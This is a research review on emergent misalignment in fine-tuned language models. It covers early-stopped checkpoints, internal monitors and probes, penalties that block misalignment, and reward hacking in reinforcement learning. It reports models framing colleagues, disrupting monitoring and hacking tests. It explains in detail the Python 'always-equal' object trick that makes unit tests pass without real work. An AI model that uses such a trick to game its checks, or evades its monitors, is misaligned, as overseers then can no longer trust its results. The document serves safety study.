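| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the last clean checkpoint had 93% of the skill, and in five of the seven runs it had at least 90%. The skill here is writing insecure code, which stands in for the useful abilities that fine-tuning normally teaches.

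The researchers had no intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and the gap between it and its twin shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

The period before misalignment appeared varied too much for a fixed stopping rule. Qwen3-235B stayed free of misalignment until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. Developers would therefore have to test for misalignment throughout every run rather than reuse a stopping point from an earlier one.

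### How clean is a clean checkpoint?

The researchers called a checkpoint clean if they detected no significant difference between it and its twin, so a clean checkpoint may still differ. With seed 100, the finished DeepSeek-V3.1-Base model counted as clean because its score, 1.34 points below its twin's, was not significantly different (*p* = 0.205), even though the finished Qwen3-235B model counted as misaligned with a gap of only 1.02 points. The DeepSeek comparison may have relied on few completions, because the researchers left out those that were just code.

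The search also tends to pick checkpoints that are too late, because it works backwards from the end of the run and accepts the first one that passes. Suppose a model has become misaligned, and the test detects this 80% of the time at each of the next three checkpoints. There is a 49% chance that at least one of them passes as clean, in which case the search would choose a misaligned checkpoint. This matters less for DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

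A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and accept a checkpoint only if the data ruled out a larger gap. It would also require retesting the chosen checkpoint on new sentences, so that the answers used to choose it are not the only evidence that it is clean.

A checkpoint can also pass one test and do badly on another. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 passed the sentence test as late as step 36. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it was significantly worse than its twin at every checkpoint after step 3. Only five of the 15 cases with either problem had both.

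The two early-stopped models tested were also vulnerable to hostile system prompts, such as instructions to be malicious or evil. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the model trained on secure code. Under the "evil" prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after early stopping, 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B it may mainly have hidden it, much as later safety training did in the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested.

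Choosing an early checkpoint also compares points along one run, where the number of insecure examples, the skill and the misalignment all grow together, so it is not a branched experiment. The researchers attribute the misalignment to overtraining, meaning training that continues after the model has learned the task, but misalignment may just need more examples than the skill does, whether or not the skill has levelled off.

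Branching could at least show how far the change had gone by the last step at which the model tested clean. A team could restore a snapshot of DeepSeek-V3.1 from step 8, then train one branch on more insecure code and another on secure code for the remaining 32 steps. If misalignment appeared only in the first branch, it required the later insecure examples. If it appeared in both, the change was already under way at step 8, even though the model had tested clean then.

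### When the task and the misalignment come together

The same researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. On average, the last clean checkpoint came only 39% of the way through the fall in training loss. No model had a clean checkpoint with 90% of the fall complete, and one had none at all. The researchers suggest this is because advice that endangers patients is already close to the harmful attitudes that the sentence test measures.

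The 93% and 39% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures skill on new coding tasks and the second measures loss, which can keep falling after a skill test has reached its maximum. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the medical run described earlier, in which invented facts gave at most about a dozen steps of warning.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found little sign of a safe period. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules. They found no run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned. The small differences between runs shrank further as they added test questions.

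These findings may be compatible with the late onset in the coding runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all the measured coding skill by step 8, but its training loss may have kept falling after that. Misalignment could then look late when plotted against skill but gradual against loss. Zhang and colleagues varied only the learning-rate schedule, so a different kind of change might still separate learning the task from becoming misaligned.

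Developers could reduce testing by using the internal monitor designed by Nghiem and colleagues, which needs only the activations from 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the internal shift reached its full size by step 10 in all four models, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. The monitor may therefore need recalibrating for each kind of training.

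### Is there a sharp turn to watch for?

A sudden internal change at the onset of misalignment would be an ideal warning sign. Rao and colleagues looked for the change of direction in the weights that Turner and colleagues had reported. For each step, they took the weights from five steps before and five steps after, subtracted the current weights from each, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction.

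The spike came too late to serve as a warning, because misaligned answers had already become common soon after training on risky advice began. The later rises and falls in the cosine would have caused many false alarms.

This doesn't show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one dataset. They also compare the spike from a run with a very small set of added weights to a misalignment curve that appears to come from a run with a larger set.

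Broad misalignment may have no distinct starting point. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first training step would change a 14-billion-parameter model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code increased this preference more than a step on the same code presented as educational material. The increase on each group of questions also predicted much of how far the preference would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77–0.80.

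Nadaf's measure isn't a usable warning either, because a first training step on ordinary harmless conversation pushed the model even more strongly in the same direction. After training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2%). The measure detects a general drift that any fine-tuning seems to cause, and only a small part of it is due to bad intent in the data.

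### How easily misalignment reverses

If misalignment were easy to reverse, catching it early would matter less. Rao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. The result looked remarkable at first, because about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back.

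The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Their abstract says that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their detailed results show only that the model no longer gained lasting immunity to further bad training. It still realigned soon after it began training on safe advice.

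It therefore remains plausible that the misalignment can be reversed quickly, and OpenAI's thirty-step repair is separate evidence for this. The evidence that a repaired model stays repaired is much weaker.

### The same treatment before and after

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, used the same treatments to repair misalignment and to prevent it. They worked with GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. The misaligning data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or unpopular tastes in art, but in this comparison they tested GPT-4.1 only with the art data.

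Each of the four treatments had 2,000 examples. One consisted of correct financial advice, one of correct medical advice, and one of general-knowledge questions. In the fourth, called self-recognition, the model had to pick which of two news summaries it had written. The researchers measured misalignment as the average of four scores: untruthful answers, misaligned answers to general questions, attempts to disrupt a monitoring system, and attempts to frame a colleague.

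The four treatments repaired GPT-4.1 about equally well, reducing its average score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Their effects differed more on the open models, where correct advice worked best.

The treatments differed much more as prevention, given before the misaligning data, than as repair. In GPT-4.1, all four treatments lowered the average score, but only self-recognition improved every score, and correct advice made untruthful answers more common. In Qwen2.5-32B, correct advice worked best as a repair, but giving it first made the misalignment from risky financial advice worse than giving no preparation. Self-recognition never made misalignment substantially worse, although correct medical advice protected Seed-OSS-36B against risky financial advice better than self-recognition did.

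These results show that a treatment that repairs misalignment well doesn't necessarily prevent it well, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. In the repair experiments, the model trained on the good examples last, while in the prevention experiments it trained on the bad ones last. Prevention could look weaker only because the most recent training has the most influence. A fairer test would insert the same treatment at different points in otherwise identical long runs of bad examples, then end every run with the same data.

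Tagade and colleagues think self-recognition helps because emergent misalignment disrupts the model's sense of its own character. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave inconsistent answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. Training the open models on the summary task with random labels also made misalignment worse, whether this training came before or after the harmful data. But random labels could also have damaged the models more generally, so this result supports the explanation without establishing it.

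Repair may work differently, by restoring abilities that the harmful training damaged. Training Qwen2.5-32B to count words reduced misalignment after two of the harmful datasets, both of which had made the model worse at counting, but had no effect after bad medical advice, which had made it better at counting. This evidence comes from only three datasets and one model.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give another example of preparation that backfired. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards the model approved of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack. Its overall misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25–0.36 in five runs without the documents.

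Putting the same message in the model's prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the rise in misalignment. The beliefs a model expresses before training are therefore a poor predictor of how that training will affect it.

### Blocking misalignment during training

Nadaf tried to block misalignment inside the model. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. A few directions in the activations captured most of this difference across four unrelated subjects.

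Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf let the model become misaligned and removed the directions only while it was answering, the rate fell by about a third. But removing them during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, as the share of answers that followed the bad advice fell from 90% to zero. The method may therefore have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, rather than stopping it from generalising.

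Three attempts to edit the weights after training failed. In one, Nadaf edited the weights to remove the directions and then gradually added them back to the activations. Misalignment returned at the same strength as in an unedited model. A better-targeted edit might still work. All three edits used the same method to convert directions in the activations into weight changes, and Nadaf found that these changes overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict.

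Intervening during training isn't enough by itself either. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from such a direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, preserved much more of the trained behaviour. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after it became misaligned, using a tool that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features. They selected 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on changes to those features:

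total loss = task loss + *λ* × the average over tokens of Σ max(0, *s*(*z* − *z*₀))².

For each feature, *z* is the activation in the model being trained and *z*₀ is the activation in the original model. The sign *s* is +1 if misalignment goes with an increase in the feature's activation and −1 if it goes with a decrease. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

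The researchers found the features using financial advice and reused them in six subjects. After one pass through the training data, misalignment was 93% lower on average than without the penalty. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Training can therefore produce the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment, at least for a while.

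With further passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To find out how, Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the original model into the misaligned one at the penalised layer. The misalignment disappeared, so it still passed through that layer, probably in features the penalty didn't cover. They searched the misaligned model and found more such features, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

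An experiment that ended after one pass would have missed the return of misalignment. The method also needs a misaligned model to identify the features, so it can prevent misalignment in later runs but not in the first. Nadaf's directions avoid this problem because they come from the original model. Misalignment did not return in a second pass with these directions removed, but the model also lost the trained behaviour.

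### Does broad misalignment follow the onset of hacking?

In reinforcement learning, the onset of reward hacking might serve as a warning of broad misalignment. Developers could pause a run when hacking rises sharply and check the model for it, but the warning would be reliable only if broad misalignment consistently followed hacking.

The evidence from open models is mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to hack in most settings. When the models learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows misalignment in the four Olmo runs that used documents.

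| Model and seed | Average over six tests | General questions | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

All four models hacked, but the rate at which they framed a colleague ranged from 15% to 65%, and this one scenario accounts for much of the average. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became only minimally more misaligned even when it learned to hack. A control run with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking may not explain the whole increase.

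The study gives little information about when misalignment develops. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. In the others, they tested a single checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. If misalignment usually develops later than hacking, they may have tested those models too soon to see it.

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent link between hacking and misalignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, without the synthetic documents, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as hacking increased sharply, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. It also stayed lower in separate control runs with the loopholes closed, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have caused the increase.

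*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that the same model did not become misaligned after training on insecure code. The two studies used different training and different tests. One tested the model with unfinished sentences, while the other mostly used longer scenarios in which the model could take harmful actions. Finding no misalignment with one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the other kind would find none.

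Researchers also disagree about whether prompts that permit hacking can stop it from leading to misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that such prompts kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit in a 7-billion-parameter model, and runs with these prompts had the highest rates on two of their tests.

A branched experiment could test the link between hacking and misalignment more directly. Researchers would restore a snapshot from just before hacking takes off, then close the loopholes in one branch and leave them open in the other. Testing both branches every few training steps would show whether hacking causes the rise in misalignment and how soon the rise follows. If it followed within a few steps, the onset of hacking would come too late to serve as a warning, and developers would have to look for an earlier sign.

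## What can each stage reveal that the other cannot?

Two researchers studying the same model, one near the onset of hacking and the other at saturation, can explain its behaviour quite differently, and each explanation can fit the evidence from its stage. The clearest case is the always-equal trick, for which Beigi and colleagues' coding model gave different reasons at different points in training.

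### One trick, three explanations

The hack exploits the way Python compares two values. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and a test runs the model's function on [3, 1, 2] and checks whether the result equals [1, 2, 3]. Python makes that check by calling the returned object's comparison method. If the function returns an object whose comparison method always returns True instead of a list, the test passes even though the function hasn't sorted anything.

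| Step | Program | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sorts the list with a built-in function | The function returns the list in ascending order |
| 40 | Returns the always-equal object | The object ensures equality with the target |
| 80 | Returns the always-equal object | This may not truly count, but it is worth submitting |
| 140 | Returns the always-equal object | This does not solve the problem, but the tests will accept it |

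Studying only the late model would suggest that it had cheated knowingly from the start. The model from step 40 would also be misleading on its own, because it gives no sign that the model would keep using the trick after its reasoning had begun to describe the trick accurately.

This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it fits the trend across their fixed set of hacks. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of hacks that the model's reasoning treated as correct fell from 82% to 14%. The share it described as wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 34% at step 80 and 74% at step 200. The reasoning expressed uncertainty about the rest.

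Because the hacks were the same at both stages, the shift can't come from the model writing different ones later. But the model was judging finished programs, which may not show how it reasoned when it wrote its own. It may have become better at spotting bad programs without any change in why it hacked. The judgements also vary within each stage. If you read three of the step-40 judgements at random, there is a 55% chance that all three would call the hack correct, and you would then miss the minority in which the model already admitted the problem.

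The trend may not be general, because *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that rationalising became more common during reinforcement learning in other settings.

### Stated reasons may matter less later

A late model's stated reasons may also have little influence on what it does. One researcher informally tested a released checkpoint of an open model that had learned to hack in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. With all its written reasoning removed, the model still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. It implemented the hack correctly but failed badly at the actual problems, so it apparently needed the reasoning to solve them but not to hack.

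This is a small observation, with no early checkpoint for comparison. But if Beigi and colleagues' late model is similar, its remark that the tests will accept the trick may describe a habit more than a decision, which would make the "knowing cheat" explanation doubtful too.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence. In one of their environments, each maths problem came with its correct answer disguised as an ID number. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short at various points, made it answer immediately, and measured the average reward. Once a model began to hack, it could earn the reward after only a small part of its reasoning, whereas a control model trained without the loophole needed most of its reasoning. Reasoning length changed in similar ways in both models, so it would not have revealed the difference on its own.

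Written reasoning can gain or lose influence over a model's answers during training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks and measured how much shortening its reasoning changed the probability of its final answer. This influence fell in 19 tasks and ended close to zero in 18, but it rose reliably in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Researchers who use written reasoning to explain a hack should therefore measure its influence at each checkpoint.

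### What the onset offers, and how much data it takes

Around the onset, a model still gives both honest and hacked answers to the same problem. Comparing these answers keeps the weights and the problem constant, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect hacking itself. Researchers can find such pairs in training logs. Deng and colleagues, for example, recorded 16 to 64 answers per problem at every step and labelled each correct, hacking or other.

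The table shows how the supply changes with the hack rate. The 49% and 12% success rates come from Beigi and colleagues' run, and the 35% is an assumed value between them. The last column assumes that the model behaves the same way on every problem.

| Hack rate | Correct answers | Answers needed to collect 100 hacks | Groups of 16 with both a hack and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 100,000 | 1.6% |
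| 2% | 49% | 5,000 | 28% |
| 25% | 35% | 400 | 99% |
| 65% | 12% | 154 | 87% |

Matched pairs are therefore most common partway through the rise, not when the first hacks appear. The 87% at saturation is probably too high for a real run, because the late model may solve a few easy problems and hack nearly all the others, leaving few problems that produce both kinds of answer.

At a hack rate of 2%, the 5,000 answers would fill about 20 training batches of 256, so taking them from the training log would mix answers from about 20 slightly different versions of the model. It is better to load a single checkpoint and generate the answers without training it. This is practical at 2%, but at 0.1% the same number of hacks would require almost twice as many answers as a whole 200-step run produces.

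Testing a remedy is also harder early on. If a remedy halves a 2% hack rate, researchers need about 2,300 answers with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it halves a 65% rate, they need about 35 of each.

Early records also let researchers trace how a hack spread, from the problem where the trick first earned reward to the problems where it appeared next. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify training problems that contributed disproportionately to hacking, and real training runs confirmed that acting on this information delayed the onset of hacking. Once a late model hacks almost everywhere, researchers can learn little from it about which problems started the hacking.

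Researchers can also watch a finished model discover a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a 2026 study, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, kept a memory between games, and could cheat by using the hidden solution. They often needed several games to find the hack, and after using it once they almost always used it again. These experiments can show how a model finds a hack, but not how reward turns that discovery into a lasting tendency, because the model's weights don't change between games.

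### What saturation offers, and what it mixes together

Beigi and colleagues derived their internal directions from a late model because it provided plenty of examples. Those examples also let them test the directions on a type of exploit they had left out. The directions scored 0.81–0.86 on AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). They were therefore not tied to a single type of exploit, but this test doesn't show whether they work equally well at another stage.

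A detector trained on extreme cases can sometimes detect milder ones. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of three models on ordinary instructions and another entirely on examples of reward hacking. They trained detectors on the activations of these copies, then tested the detectors on other copies whose training data was 5–90% hacks. The table shows how closely the detectors' results matched an AI judge's, measured by F1 score. Missed hacks and false alarms both lower this score, which has a maximum of 1.

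| Share of hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Only the Llama detector did worse on the milder case. However, the detectors had learned to distinguish two differently trained copies, not honest and hacked answers from the same copy, so they may partly respond to other differences between the training sets, such as style.

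Comparisons between early and late models in reinforcement learning have the same problem. In Beigi and colleagues' run, success on the complete tests collapsed as hacking became dominant, so an internal difference between early and late checkpoints could reflect learned cheating, lost programming skill, or both.

Some of the missing skill was probably unused rather than lost. The model could still write correct programs when no tests were involved, and correct solutions became common again under the true reward. But the switch to that reward came before hacking levelled off, and the new training may have retaught some of the skill. Skills can also fade in long runs. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), performance on subjects outside the training data began to fall when the model's reasoning started getting shorter, and fell further with more training.

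Some definitions of reward hacking do not clearly separate it from a loss of ability. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking if its hacks outnumber its correct answers, or if its rate of correct answers drops below half the original model's. The researchers regard such a drop as a way of hacking the monitor, but the second condition would also include a model that had only become worse at the task. They separately measure performance with the loophole disabled, which better distinguishes the two.

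The pair of branches proposed earlier, one trained with the loopholes open and the other with them closed, would allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers would test both without any loophole and compare their internal activity only on problems that both can still solve. This would remove most of the effect of lost skill, though the remaining problems would tend to be easy.

### Does a finding from one stage hold at the other?

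Beigi and colleagues applied directions derived from late checkpoints to earlier ones, but not the reverse. Their method can therefore only detect early activity that resembles the late kind. If the first hacks came from a mistaken belief that worked differently inside the model, the late directions could miss it, and the measured onset of exploit reasoning would be the step at which its late form appeared.

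Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested transfer in the other direction. They trained probes, small predictors that read a model's internal state, to forecast whether a 7-billion-parameter model would answer questions correctly. A probe that read the model's activations directly, trained on the checkpoint at step 200,000, had an AUROC of 0.76 there and 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another kind, which relied on adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57, probably because those adjustments went out of date as the weights changed. A failure to transfer can therefore come from the probe as well as from a change in the behaviour. These probes predicted ordinary success during the initial training on text, so the figures may not apply to hacking.

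A probe trained at one stage can work at the other even when the internal directions at the two stages differ, so comparing the directions is not a substitute for testing the probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models and applied them unchanged to later models built from those four. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

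A direction taken from one model can also fail badly in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, which then became more misaligned. The two had trained on different data, so they may have had less in common than two stages of one run. The study also found that a measurement from the original model was informative about behaviour after training. The closer a prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice).

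To test transfer properly, researchers would build one probe at each stage and apply both probes at both stages. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this across 16 combinations of training and prompting, and treats high accuracy outside a probe's original setting as evidence that the probe doesn't depend on quirks of that setting.

| Probe built at | Low score at onset | Low score at saturation |
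|---|---|---|
| Onset | Too few examples, or no readable signal yet | Late hacks may work differently |
| Saturation | Early hacks may work differently | The probe doesn't detect hacking reliably even here |

The two "may work differently" results count only if the probe trained at the same stage as the test does well. Otherwise, hacks may just be hard to detect at that stage. Both probes should learn from the same number of examples, such as 100 hacks and 100 honest answers to the same problems, so that the late probe doesn't do better just because it had more data. Each stage probably needs its own alarm threshold. In Tsatsos's experiments, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19–34% in another.

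A probe can detect hacking without revealing its cause, so researchers need to test explanations separately. If the early model mistakes the always-equal object for a real solution, a prompt note that the function must return an actual list should reduce hacking. If the late model uses the object because the tests accept it, a note that the tests now reject such objects should work better. Researchers could try both notes at both stages, along with a neutral note of the same length. If neither note affected the late model, hacking might have become a habit that no longer depends on either belief.
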